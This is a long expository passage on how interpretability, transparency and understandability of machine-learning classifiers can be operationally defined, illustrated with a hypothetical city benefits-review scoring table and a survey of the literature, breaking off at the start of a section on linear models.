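# Interpretability, understandability and transparency of machine-learning classifiers: operational definitions for sensitive settings

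## What is a classifier, and what would an operational definition of interpretability look like?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for instance, sorts email into spam and non-spam. Lenders use classifiers to judge whether an applicant is likely to default on a loan, doctors consult them about diagnoses, and judges in some countries see a classifier's prediction before they decide on bail. Because these decisions can have serious consequences, legislators, standards bodies and researchers ask for classifiers that are interpretable, understandable or transparent, but they use these words in conflicting ways. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) found little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it. They wrote that existing evaluations relied largely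 on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it."

An operational definition replaces that notion with a procedure. It states what to measure, and how, to decide whether or to what extent a term applies. Writing one for interpretability requires some idea of what a classifier contains.

### Features, scores and thresholds

A classifier uses only features, which are recorded properties of the input, such as an age, a blood pressure or a yes/no answer on a form. For example, a city office that pays benefits and cannot check every claim by hand might use a classifier to flag some claims for review. The classifier uses four yes/no features, and each "yes" adds points.

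| Feature | Points for "yes" |
|---|---|
| A: income changed recently | 3 |
| B: a document is missing | 2 |
| C: the office corrected an earlier claim | 2 |
| D: irregular working hours | 1 |

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score is 3A + 2B + 2C + 1D. The number in front of each feature is its weight. A score of 4 or more means review, so 4 is the threshold.

Suppose a claimant's income changed last month and they work irregular hours, but their papers are complete and the office has never corrected an earlier claim. The score is 3×1 + 2×0 + 2×0 + 1×1 = 4, so the claim goes to review. Another claimant also works irregular hours and left out a document, but had no change of income and no earlier correction. That score is 3×0 + 2×1 + 2×0 + 1×1 = 3, one point below the threshold, so the claim passes without review. No single feature can trigger a review, because the largest weight is 3.

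A linear model multiplies each feature by a constant weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. When the weights are small whole numbers, so that a person can do the sum without a computer, the model is usually called a scoring system. Medicine has many of them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one for sleep apnea, a disorder of breathing during sleep. It gives 4 points for an age of 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and 2 more for an index of at least 40, and it subtracts 6 if the patient is a woman. Any total above 1 counts as a positive screen. A woman of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index below 30 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and screens positive; without the hypertension she would score −2.

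Experts can set such weights by judgment. In machine learning, a training procedure sets them from past cases. The city office would supply old claims together with what its inspectors found in each, and the procedure would search for weights whose output agrees with those findings as often as possible. Rudin and colleagues write the search as minimising a sum:

average loss on past cases + C × interpretability penalty

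The loss measures how wrong the classifier is. The penalty might be the number of non-zero weights, and the constant C sets how much accuracy the designer would give up for a smaller model. Rounding the weights from ordinary training to get whole-number points can discard useful features. If training yields weights of 5.3 and 6.1 and many weights around 0.3 or below, rounding leaves 5, 6 and zeros, and the discarded features may together have mattered a good deal.

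### Trees, rule lists and black boxes

A classifier can also reach a class by checking conditions instead of adding points. A decision tree starts from a single question, and each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds the class. Google's *Decision trees*, a page from an online course, has a tree with two conditions (at least three legs? at least three eyes?) and three leaves, for penguin, spider and dog. A rule list is a series of if-then statements tried in order, and the first one that fits the case determines the class. The city office's score can also be written as an equivalent set of rules.

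The size of a tree depends partly on the training method. Rudin and colleagues compare two trees for the same benchmark dataset. A standard method, which picks one question at a time and never revises earlier choices, produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69% of new cases correctly. A method that searches for the best balance of accuracy and size produced a tree with 9 leaves and 73% accuracy. This shows that a large tree does not necessarily mean a complicated problem, although one small dataset is weak evidence for any broader claim.

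Many classifiers are too complex for a person to work through in this way. A neural network, for example, may combine thousands of features through millions of weights. Other classifiers may be simple enough, but their owners keep them secret. The term "black box" covers both kinds, although publishing the formula only solves the problem of secrecy.

Complex classifiers are often given post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training to account for the classifier's output. Some methods fit a small linear model to imitate the black box near one particular input. Others highlight the features that influenced the output most. Rudin and colleagues distrust both in high-stakes uses. They compare them to an estate agent who says that a price comes from the roof and the backyard but never explains how. They also argue that a simple model that matched the black box everywhere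 could replace it, so an explanation that is still needed alongside the black box must be wrong somewhere. That argument applies to explanations that try to approximate the whole classifier. An explanation of one decision can be exact for that decision without showing how the classifier makes others.

### Sensitive settings and the people in them

A setting is sensitive when a wrong or unexplained classification can seriously harm a person's health, liberty, income or rights. Rudin and colleagues see little need for interpretability in advertising, or where a person can easily check and correct the output afterwards. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it unnecessary when errors have no significant consequences, or when people have studied and tested the problem so thoroughly that they trust the system's results. They include aircraft collision avoidance among these exemptions, so they do not think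 high stakes alone make interpretability necessary. Rudin and colleagues lean towards requiring it in a similar case, because even a very reliable self-driving car would cause trouble if it crashed and nobody could find out why.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need interpretability when they have formulated the problem incompletely. A lender, for example, may want a fair classifier but be unable to write down everything that "fair" includes. No test on past data can then certify that the classifier is fair, because the test would need the missing definition. If people can follow how the classifier reaches its decisions, they at least have a chance of noticing what the formulation left out. Similarly, the city office can count how many reviews turned up an error, but it has no complete statement of which claimants it would be wrong to single out.

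Several people need to understand a decision by the city office, and they need to know different things. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles around a machine-learning system, most of which have an obvious counterpart here. The claimant wants to know why the office picked this claim, and what to dispute if the reason is wrong. The clerk who enters the data has to get the inputs right and pass on the result. The official who acts on the score has to judge whether a review makes sense. An auditor looks at outputs over many claims, perhaps for signs of discrimination. The developer wants to find faults and improve performance. The sixth role belongs to the people whose records trained the system, who may not know that it exists.

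In Doshi-Velez and Kim's vocabulary, the claimant needs local interpretability, the reasons for one decision, and the auditor needs global interpretability, the patterns in the classifier's behaviour as a whole. The time available also differs, since a clerk may have a minute per claim and an auditor several days. Their interests can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they can follow. The same worry arises here because the claimant with exactly 4 points could escape review by describing irregular hours as regular.

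### What makes a definition operational

Operational definitions come from physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that Percy Bridgman produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where no instrument could measure it. In 1927 he answered that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Measuring an object with a ruler and measuring the distance to the moon by timing light are different operations, so strictly they define different concepts. Bridgman allowed one name for both only if the two operations give the same numbers wherever both can be used. Psychologists adopted the approach too. Edward Tolman, for example, measured hunger in his rat experiments as the time since the last feeding.

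Hardly anyone now accepts the strong form of the doctrine, that a word means only the procedure used to measure it. If "hunger" just meant hours without food, it would make no sense to ask whether hours without food are a good measure of hunger, yet this is a reasonable question. Later psychologists kept operational definitions as tools they could revise when the definitions conflicted with the rest of a word's meaning.

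The textbook chapter *Interpretability* defines interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and also as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. Only the second definition is operational, because an experimenter can show people the model and some inputs, ask them for the outputs and count the correct answers. The city office could run this test by giving ten clerks the points table and twenty claims. Another operational definition is the number of features with non-zero weights, which is four here. By Bridgman's caution, short models and predictable models should both be called interpretable only if experiments show that the two measures correlate.

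In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) separate a construct, the abstract thing people care about, from its operationalization, the measurement that stands in for it. They trace many harms of computer systems to a mismatch between the two. One example, taken from Human Rights Watch, is Universal Credit, a British benefits system that added up wages over a rolling month starting on the day the claimant applied. Someone with a monthly salary of £1,000, paid on March 30 and again on April 29, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result. If the city office computed feature A in the same way, a claimant whose pay had never changed would get 3 points. Everyone could follow the arithmetic, but one of its inputs would be wrong. So a definition that tests only whether people can follow the arithmetic does not check what the features mean.

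### Three kinds of evaluation

Researchers still describe such tests using the vocabulary from Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 paper. The paper defines interpretability broadly, as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. Its scheme sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do, and covers both models that people can read directly and post-hoc explanations.

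| Kind | Who takes part | Task | In the city office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Intended users | The real task, or part of it | Do officials catch more wrongly flagged claims when they have the points table? |
| Human-grounded | People, often without expertise | A simplified task | Can volunteers work out the class of a claim from the table? |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal proxy | How many non-zero weights does the model have? |

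An application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence because it measures how well the system serves its intended purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with those that people write for one another, which is a demanding baseline. But experts' time is expensive, and a result about benefit officials in one city may not carry over to doctors, or even to another office with a different workload.

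Human-grounded evaluation is cheaper and allows more control. Participants may choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation they predict the output for a given input, and in counterfactual simulation they say what change to the input would change the output. For the claim with 4 points, a correct counterfactual answer is "regular working hours". Tests like these can show that one form of model is easier to follow than another under, say, time pressure, but not whether people who follow it also make better decisions.

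Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed online participants photographs of meals, with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients and was right 75% of the time. The AI's explanation was either a set of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and 62% preferred the similar meals. In another, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, people reached the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists. The prediction task had not revealed this difference, and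 most people in the second experiment preferred the explanation that helped them less when the AI was wrong. The team repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The participants were paid online workers with nothing at stake, so the percentages are a poor guide to how benefit officials would perform, but the warning about simplified tasks still applies.

Functionally grounded evaluation needs no participants, and anyone can repeat it and get the same number. It suits methods at an early stage and cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. It can show that one model is smaller than another, or more accurate at the same size, but evidence that a smaller model helps people has to come from earlier experiments on people, which may not exist. It also does not always allow models to be compared. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how one would rank a model that uses few features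 against one that uses few prototypes (stored example cases), when a single prototype can hold far more information than a feature.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods that divide one output among the features, reports that methods with good formal scores often fail to pick out the words in a text that people mark as evidence. This doesn't necessarily mean the scores are wrong, because a classifier may rely on words that no person would choose, and a faithful explanation should then disagree with the human markings.

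Doshi-Velez and Kim asked researchers to match the evaluation to the claim, so that anyone who says a method helps doctors would test it with doctors or on a closely related task. Few papers test their methods on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database, of which 128 (0.7%) included a human study. The true share is probably higher, since the search counted only papers whose title or abstract mentioned such a study in certain terms. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, put the share at one in five. Many of the 128 papers tested the method only by asking participants whether they found it explainable.

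The 2017 terms remain in use. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for examining explanations, describes its study with domain experts as closest to application-grounded evaluation, and the 2026 review of attribution methods still describes such evaluation as rare. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field lacks evaluation criteria more than it lacks new methods. They propose judging an insight by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. To meet that standard, the city office's points table would have to change something, such as which mistaken flags an official overturns.

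## How do transparency, interpretability and understandability differ?

The work needed to make the city office's classifier transparent, interpretable and understandable would depend on whose definitions the office followed. Some authors use two of the words as synonyms, and others give them conflicting meanings. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for classifying explanation methods, describes three positions on how interpretability relates to explainability. Some researchers hold that a model with a visible mechanism can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that explainable models are always interpretable, but that interpretable models do not always yield valid explanations. Many surveys and applied papers use the two words as synonyms.

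The choice of definition determines what evidence the office needs to prove that its classifier is transparent. Publishing a file would satisfy one author's definition, but another's would require a study with claimants.

### Transparency as openness or as comprehension

*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey on the origins of the data behind language models, uses transparency in its ordinary sense of "being open". It counts a model as transparent when its developer discloses the architecture and parameters. *Interpretability Is Not Explainability* (Porcedda, 2023), which proposes a way to quantify explanations in educational software, gives a more exact definition. A system is transparent if its inner mechanism is accessible, including the definition of the algorithm and, for any output, a reconstruction of every operation that led to it. Neither definition requires that anyone be able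 to follow the disclosed material.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018), the most influential account, describes transparency as the opposite of "black-boxness" and says that it suggests some understanding of how the model works. Lipton distinguishes three forms of transparency, according to what a person has to understand.

| Form of transparency | What it requires | The city office's points score |
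|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (the whole model) | A person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time | Yes: one short sum |
| Decomposability (the parts) | Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation | Yes: every feature has a plain name |
| Algorithmic transparency (the training) | People know how the training procedure behaves, for example that it always reaches a single solution | Depends on how the office set the weights |

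"Reasonable time" is a matter of judgment, but Lipton notes that human capacity is limited enough to keep disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. Simulatability can also refer either to the size of the model or to the computation needed for one prediction. A decision tree that asks twelve questions along every path can have 4,096 leaves, too many for anyone to grasp the whole tree, but anyone could use it to classify a single case. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or trees are inherently interpretable, because a very large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

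Decomposability excludes even short models if their features are anonymous or heavily engineered. One weakness is that a weight that looks intuitive can depend on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether it also has indicators for old age, infancy and weak immunity. If frail people get vaccinated more often, a model without those indicators may give vaccination a positive weight, as if it raised the risk. Likewise, the 2 points for a missing document in the city office's score measure what a missing document adds once the other three features are in the sum, and a different set of features could give a different number.

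Linear models do best on algorithmic transparency. Mathematicians can often prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but no such guarantee exists for the usual methods of training deep neural networks. Lipton adds that human decision-makers have none of the three forms of transparency.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) adopted these terms but changed how they relate. They call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself, and they nest the three forms of transparency, so every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. For example, anyone can calculate a sum of four features with meaningless code names, so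 it is simulatable, but it isn't decomposable. The nesting works only because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define simulatability to include decomposability.

Other papers define transparency in ways that are further from openness. Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability*, apply the term to a model's features. The inputs, and any intermediate values the model computes from them, must either match how people understand those inputs or relate to one another in a clinically meaningful way. Taken literally, this means a hospital's model could be transparent even if its weights were secret, provided that its features were things like age and a test score. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes that transparency should mean accessibility and understandability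 to people without technical training. Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, regard transparency as a relationship between an algorithm and its users rather than a property of the model, so establishing it requires evaluating the system with users.

### Interpretability in the user or in the model

Authors disagree in a similar way about interpretability. In *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine*, Combi, Amico and colleagues (2022) define it in terms of the user, as "the degree to which a user can intuit the cause of a decision", and include how consistently a person can predict the model's results from experience with it. Understandability is "the degree to which a user can ascertain how the system works". They add usability, which is how easily people can learn to operate the system, and usefulness,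 which is whether it meets their needs. They consider a system explainable when it has all four properties.

Their definition of interpretability combines the ability to predict a classifier's output with the ability to identify what caused it, but a person can have one without the other. A nurse who has worked with an alarm for years may predict well when it will go off without any idea of what causes it. A claimant may know exactly what caused one review and still be unable to predict the next. The definition also allows a secret classifier to become interpretable as people grow familiar with it, even if the classifier hasn't changed and nothing about it has been disclosed.

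*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) turns the distinction between causes and workings into lists of what a hospital's development team should prepare before any clinical evaluation.

| Interpretability: one patient's result | Understandability: the system as a whole |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution: which inputs most influenced this prediction | An inspectable method of combining component models, such as a weighted sum with stated coefficients |
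| Temporal explanation: which period or change mattered, such as six hours of falling scores on a coma scale | Documentation of the architecture, training, data preparation and versions, and of the patients in the data |
| Modality attribution: how much came from notes, images or vital signs | Global feature importance: which features matter across all patients |

A doctor who responds to an intensive-care alarm needs the items in the left column, and a team that evaluates the system afterwards needs those in the right column. Doshi-Velez and Kim call these local and global interpretability, so their "interpretability" covers both columns, while the other pair of authors uses the word only for the left one. Bakumenko and colleagues use "Transparent Design" for both columns together. Clinicians may not distinguish between the columns either. Bakumenko and colleagues quote an intensive-care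 clinician from an earlier interview study who "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are".

The lists are operational because a reviewer can check whether each item exists. Bakumenko and colleagues also ask teams to test the explanations. Masking a feature that an explanation lists as important should change the prediction substantially, and two nearly identical patients should get similar explanations. The lists cannot establish interpretability or understandability as Combi and colleagues define them, since both definitions concern what a user can do. Bakumenko and colleagues say that usability and usefulness require studies with users. By the definitions they quote, so do interpretability and understandability. A team with a complete set of documents has prepared for such a study, but the study could still fail.

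Porcedda defines interpretability without reference to the user. A system is interpretable when some functional or statistical rule, such as a formula or a set of if-then statements, can link its outputs to its inputs. Interpretability is scored from 0 to 1. A fully accessible system scores 1 by definition, and an inaccessible one scores 0 unless a second, accessible model imitates it. In that case, the score depends on how faithful the imitation is and whether it covers all inputs or only some. Porcedda therefore gives a score of 1 to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with a boundary computed from the training examples closest to that boundary. By the same reasoning, a neural network with a billion published weights and a four-line points table would both score 1, so the definition cannot help anyone choose between them.

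Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, takes nearly the opposite view. A classifier's degree of interpretability is proportional to a given person's capacity to understand the decision process from the classifier alone. Leblanc calls this person the judge and treats the verdict as an opinion, so two judges may differ completely. The condition "from the classifier alone", an idea that comes from Rudin, is important because it excludes post-hoc explanations. Transparency is then one aspect of interpretability, namely knowing the role of each parameter and feature and how they interact.

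These authors therefore disagree about how transparency and interpretability are related. Leblanc treats transparency as part of interpretability. So does *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), where fully understanding a model's structure depends partly on access (whether people can query the model), openness (whether its developers have released the parameters and code) and documentation. Bakumenko and colleagues treat interpretability as part of transparency. Joyce and colleagues treat the two as separate components of understandability.

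### Explanations that nobody understands

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) draw on the philosophy of science to argue that even the most complex neural network is explainable. On the accounts they survey, an explanation connects the thing to be explained with premises or mechanisms through a definite process. For instance, a steel ball rolls across a table when somebody brings a magnet near. The movement can be deduced from the magnet's presence and the law that magnets attract ferrous metals. Adding the surface friction, the starting distance and more detailed laws of force makes the explanation harder to follow, but it remains an explanation because the movement can still be deduced.

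Erasmus and colleagues apply this to a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. The network has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on 41,479 images. In tests on 8,977 other images, its classifications matched expert assessments 77% of the time. To explain one of these classifications, someone could list the input values, every weight and the rule that the network picks the most probable category, and then deduce the output. Erasmus and colleagues accept that hardly anyone would find this explanation satisfying.

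Understanding requires an explanation, but it also requires that the person grasp the explanation or find it intelligible. An engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not, and added complexity can make it too hard for both to understand. The paper therefore describes explanation as indefeasible by complexity and understanding as defeasible by it. It concludes that the familiar trade-off between accuracy and explainability, where it exists at all, is between accuracy and understanding.

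Interpretation, in this account, is something a person does to an explanation in order to produce a more understandable one. This can happen in several ways:

- Someone replaces an unnamed variable *v* with its meaning, such as "radiologically white tissue".
- Someone narrows the range of cases. If a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number, then "the output equals the input" is a correct explanation for all positive inputs.
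- Someone replaces the network's function *f* with a simpler function *g* whose outputs are close to it, for example by keeping the squared difference between them small over all inputs.

Only the last of these is inexact. Something is interpretable if somebody can provide an interpretation of it, so the word applies primarily to explanations and only by extension to classifiers.

More pragmatic philosophers object that explanations exist for an audience, and that a list of eleven million numbers explains nothing to anyone. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they do not understand, and that this is a normal stage in learning. They also prefer to decide whether something is an explanation before judging whether it is a good one. The dispute is partly about words, but it affects what people should demand of classifiers. Anyone who adopts Erasmus and colleagues' usage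 should stop demanding "explainable" classifiers, because every classifier with known weights is already explainable in that sense. They should instead demand understanding and specify who needs to understand.

### Understandability and its audience

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reach a similar position from the computing side. They treat understandability as the most essential concept in the field and define the other terms in relation to it. A model is understandable if it makes a person understand how it works "without any need for explaining its internal structure". Interpretability is the ability to explain or give meaning in terms a human can understand, and comprehensibility is the ability of a learning algorithm to represent what it has learned in such terms. They describe understandability as two-sided because it depends on both the model and the audience's skills and goals. They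 write that a logistic regression (a linear model whose output is a probability) meets all three of their levels of transparency, but that a non-expert audience may still need charts to understand it.

The use of "understandability" isn't entirely consistent. The definition concerns how the model works, but a few lines later the term refers to how well a person can understand a decision made by the model. Both are reasonable to want, and a claimant may understand a decision without understanding how the model works.

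Porcedda tries to calculate understandability. It represents a user's capacity to reproduce the system's behaviour from an explanation, and it depends on the complexity of the explanation and on how much complexity the user can tolerate. For an if-then rule the proposed complexity is

ω = (number of conditions ÷ number of different features) × (number of conditions − 1)

A rule with one condition has complexity 0. Three conditions on three different features give 3/3 × 2 = 2. If two of the three conditions concern the same feature, the result rises to 3/2 × 2 = 3. Understandability then falls as complexity grows, and one of two suggested curves is

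U = exp(−(ω / 3ω_b)²)

where ω_b is the complexity the user can tolerate. U is 1 for the simplest rule and about 0.9 when the complexity just reaches the tolerable level, and it approaches 0 for very complex rules. Explainability as a whole is the product of interpretability, the completeness of the explanation and U.

The city office's score sends a claim to review in exactly four situations: A and B, A and C, A and D, or B and C. Each of these rules has two conditions on two features, so its complexity is 2/2 × 1 = 1. Porcedda suggests either adding up the complexities of a set of rules, which gives 4 here, or averaging them, which gives 1. For a clerk with a tolerable complexity of 2, understandability is 0.64 with the sum and 0.97 with the average, and the definition does not determine which is right.

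The result also depends on how one counts conditions. In Porcedda's demonstration, on a standard dataset of iris flowers, a typical rule requires each of four measurements to lie within an interval. Counting each interval as one condition gives the reported complexity of 3, while counting the lower and upper limits separately gives 8/4 × 7 = 14. For a user who tolerates a complexity of 3, U drops from 0.89 to 0.09, although the rule has not changed. Porcedda also rates these rules as fully complete, even though the method that produced them only approximates the classifier's boundary. The most serious gap is that the paper has no estimate of ω_b for any user, so the curve remains a hypothesis about people, though a testable one.

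Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, see no need for a separate concept of understandability. They divide explainability into two properties of an explanation, interpretability and fidelity. An explanation is interpretable if it has clarity (a single rationale that stays similar for similar cases) and parsimony (a compact form). It is faithful if it is complete enough for someone to compute the output and also true to the model. Some authors reserve "intelligibility" for how well people can predict the effect of a change. Markus and colleagues consider this one possible way to measure interpretability and don't name it separately, because it doesn't describe a different goal. They treat comprehensibility and understandability the same way. They also see no need for another term for whether the model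 is open to view, because a hidden mechanism limits how accurate an explanation can be, and fidelity already covers that.

Markus and colleagues' reason is a good one as long as the explanation uses words that its readers know. An explanation written in code names can be compact, consistent, complete and correct, and so meet every condition they list, while its reader learns nothing. They do say that all their terms depend on the user, but their definitions of clarity and parsimony include nothing about the user's vocabulary.

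### Working senses

Lipton advises anyone who makes a claim about interpretability to fix a specific definition first. From here on, **transparency** means how far a classifier's form, parameters and data are open to inspection. **Interpretability** means how far a person can follow the classifier's behaviour from the model itself by additive or rule-like reasoning. **Understandability** means how far a particular audience can come to grasp the classifier or one of its decisions.

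The main reason for these choices is that each term then requires a different kind of evidence. An inspector can establish transparency by comparing what the office has released with a list of what exists. Assessing interpretability means examining the model's form and size, while assessing understandability means testing it with members of the audience. The remedies also differ. Publishing a formula does not make it shorter, and a claimant may still not know what the terms in a shorter formula mean. Each definition is also close to an established use: transparency to its use in *Tracing the Data Trail*, interpretability to Leblanc's condition that the classifier alone must suffice, and understandability to the emphasis on audience in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues and in Erasmus and colleagues.

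Leblanc would object that interpretability without a judge makes no sense, since the only reason to prefer small models is that human minds are limited. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) builds such limits into its definition. It assumes a user with a fixed vocabulary, a meaning for each symbol and limited capacity to process them. Such a user might judge an object to be round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, and therefore "small and round" to degree 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A human user can process only short conditions, although the grammar permits conditions of any length.

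The objection is correct about where the limits come from. But once a limit is stated, such as "at most five features with whole-number weights", people who disagree about what is easy can still agree on whether a model meets it. Vocabulary is harder to fix in this way because it differs between the clerk and the claimant, while the model's size is the same for both, so vocabulary belongs under understandability here. The philosopher Tim Räz has analysed the separate problem of which forms of reasoning to admit.

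### Three changes to the benefits classifier

A classifier can have some of the three properties and lack others, as three variations on the city office's classifier show. In the first, the office replaces its points table with a neural network of two million weights and publishes all the weights, the code and the training data. In the second, the office keeps the same points but gives the features code names, so the score is 3×K17 + 2×K04 + 2×K09 + 1×K22. In the third, the office uses a black box but correctly tells each claimant whose claim goes to review one change that would have avoided the review.

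| Version | Transparent | Interpretable | Understandable to the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points table with plain names, published | Yes | Yes | Probably, subject to a test |
| Network with published weights | Yes | No | No |
| Points table with code names | Formula yes, meaning of the codes no | In form | No |
| Black box with a statement of what would change the result | No | No | One decision, in part |

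A person working through the published network by hand, at ten seconds per weight, would need about 5,600 hours to process one claim, or roughly three years of full-time work, and would end up with a number but no shorter account of how it came about. Publication still lets researchers run the network on invented claims, look for discrimination and confirm that the office uses the version it says it uses. The definitions above lead to contradictory conclusions about this network. For Porcedda, it is as interpretable as a system can be, and for Erasmus and colleagues, its decisions already have explanations, but for Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, it isn't even transparent.

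**The coded points table.** The claimant learns from a letter that K17 added 3 points and K22 added 1, for a total of 4. The claimant can check the sum but cannot tell what to dispute. If an error in the records produced the 3 points, only someone who knows that K17 stands for a recent change of income can notice it. An auditor with the codebook understands the same model, so the difference lies entirely in the audience. Joyce and colleagues would deny that this model is transparent, and Lipton would call it simulatable but not decomposable.

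The remedy depends on why the codes are there. If the office has a codebook and withholds it, disclosing it solves the problem, and interpretation, as Erasmus and colleagues use the term, only requires replacing the codes with names. But another program might have computed K17 from two hundred items in the claimant's file. Then there may be no plain name to disclose, and the short final sum hides a long calculation. An assessment of interpretability should therefore state where the model begins, since this one has four features if it begins at K17 and hundreds if it begins at the claimant's file.

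**The black box with a statement.** Suppose the office tells the claimant from the earlier example, who has a recent change of income and irregular hours, that the claim would have passed without review if the hours had been regular. The statement is true, since the score would have been 3, and it gives the claimant something to check and perhaps correct. But the claim would also have passed without the change of income, with a score of 1. The office chose which of the two facts to mention. If the error is in the record of the income change, the statement leads the claimant to check the wrong record.

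The claimant also can't use the statement to predict how other claims will be decided. A neighbour with a recent change of income, a missing document and irregular hours has 6 points, and regular hours would reduce that only to 5, which still means a review. So the claimant understands something about one decision but could easily form a false belief about the rest. Combi and colleagues could say that the claimant can intuit the cause of the decision, and that the system is interpretable to that extent. It isn't interpretable in the sense adopted here, because the claimant cannot follow anything from the model itself.

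### Does understanding require transparency?

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary but insufficient for comprehension. "Ante-hoc" refers to models that are supposed to need no separate explanation. They start from the observation that whether a model is too complicated depends on who is judging it. A transparent model provides information, but people need technical skill and knowledge of the subject to reason about it. Sokol and Vogt adopt a formula from earlier work by Sokol and Flach, in which explainability is the result of applying reasoning to transparency in a given context.

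Sokol and Vogt's examples include a decision tree too large for anyone to take in and a linear model with few weights whose features are embeddings, numbers that a program has computed to represent a text or an image and that have no plain meaning. Reasoning can make the tree easier to understand. A program can pick out the short rule that applies to one case, or compare two neighbouring leaves to find what would have changed the result, and both answers are exact because they come from the tree itself. Sokol and Vogt think that reasoning helps little with the embeddings. Even a visible and fairly small model can mislead its readers. In an experiment they cite, people who looked at a drawing of a decision tree tended to take the feature at the top for the most important one, which it need not be.

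The published network and the coded points table are both good evidence that transparency is not sufficient for understanding, but this claim depends on what transparency means. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define a transparent model as one that is understandable by itself, so under their definition a transparent model that nobody understands would be a contradiction in terms. The claim is empirical only if transparency means openness, or at least something less than comprehension.

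The claim that transparency is necessary for understanding is harder to defend. In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) had already distinguished interpretable systems, whose mathematics a user can study, from comprehensible ones, which output words or images that help the user relate the input to the result. On their definitions, an interpretable system must be transparent, but a comprehensible one can be opaque. They compare this to a doctor who tells a patient about a few important test results but takes colleagues through the technical reasoning. The patient understands something without seeing how the doctor's mind works. The claimant who receives a statement about working hours is in a similar position.

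Sokol and Vogt accept that such statements can be truthful even when a separate method produces them, although each is partial and does not carry over to other cases. They could reply that the claimant understands a decision but not the classifier, and that transparency is necessary only for understanding how the classifier operates. That claim would be narrower than the one in their title.

Even the narrower thesis has exceptions. Suppose the office keeps its points table secret but lets an outsider submit test claims. Four yes/no features allow only 2⁴ = 16 different claims, so the outsider submits them all. Nine go to review, and the results show that a claim is reviewed exactly when it has A and B, A and C, A and D, or B and C. This rule fully describes the classifier's behaviour, and the outsider has found it without seeing the formula or the weights. The weights remain unknown, since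 6, 4, 4 and 2 points with a threshold of 8 would produce the same sixteen results as the office's table, but the outsider can predict what will happen to any claim without them.

This method stops working as classifiers grow. With thirty yes/no features there are more than a billion possible claims, and an outsider who can test only a small sample may miss the combinations that matter. In practice, fully understanding most large classifiers therefore requires transparency, but for small ones testing claims can be enough. The physics paper's distinction between access and openness is useful here, because an auditor with access could also check the statement about working hours without seeing the model, by submitting the same claim with regular hours, while a claimant with neither access nor openness would have to trust the office.

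## What counts as linear or rule-like reasoning?

The definition of interpretability adopted above allows additive and rule-like reasoning. The standard examples are linear models for additive reasoning and decision trees for rule-like reasoning. Researchers usually call both interpretable, but Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, looked for properties they share and found almost none.

Räz examines what a person understands about the function that a trained model computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. Räz leaves aside whether the model describes the world correctly and how training produced it. Understanding a function requires grasping it, and Räz takes the tests of grasping from the philosophy of science. Someone who grasps a function can say how the output would change if an input changed, or can anticipate the function's general behaviour without calculating.

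### Constant weights and simple partitions

A linear model has the form

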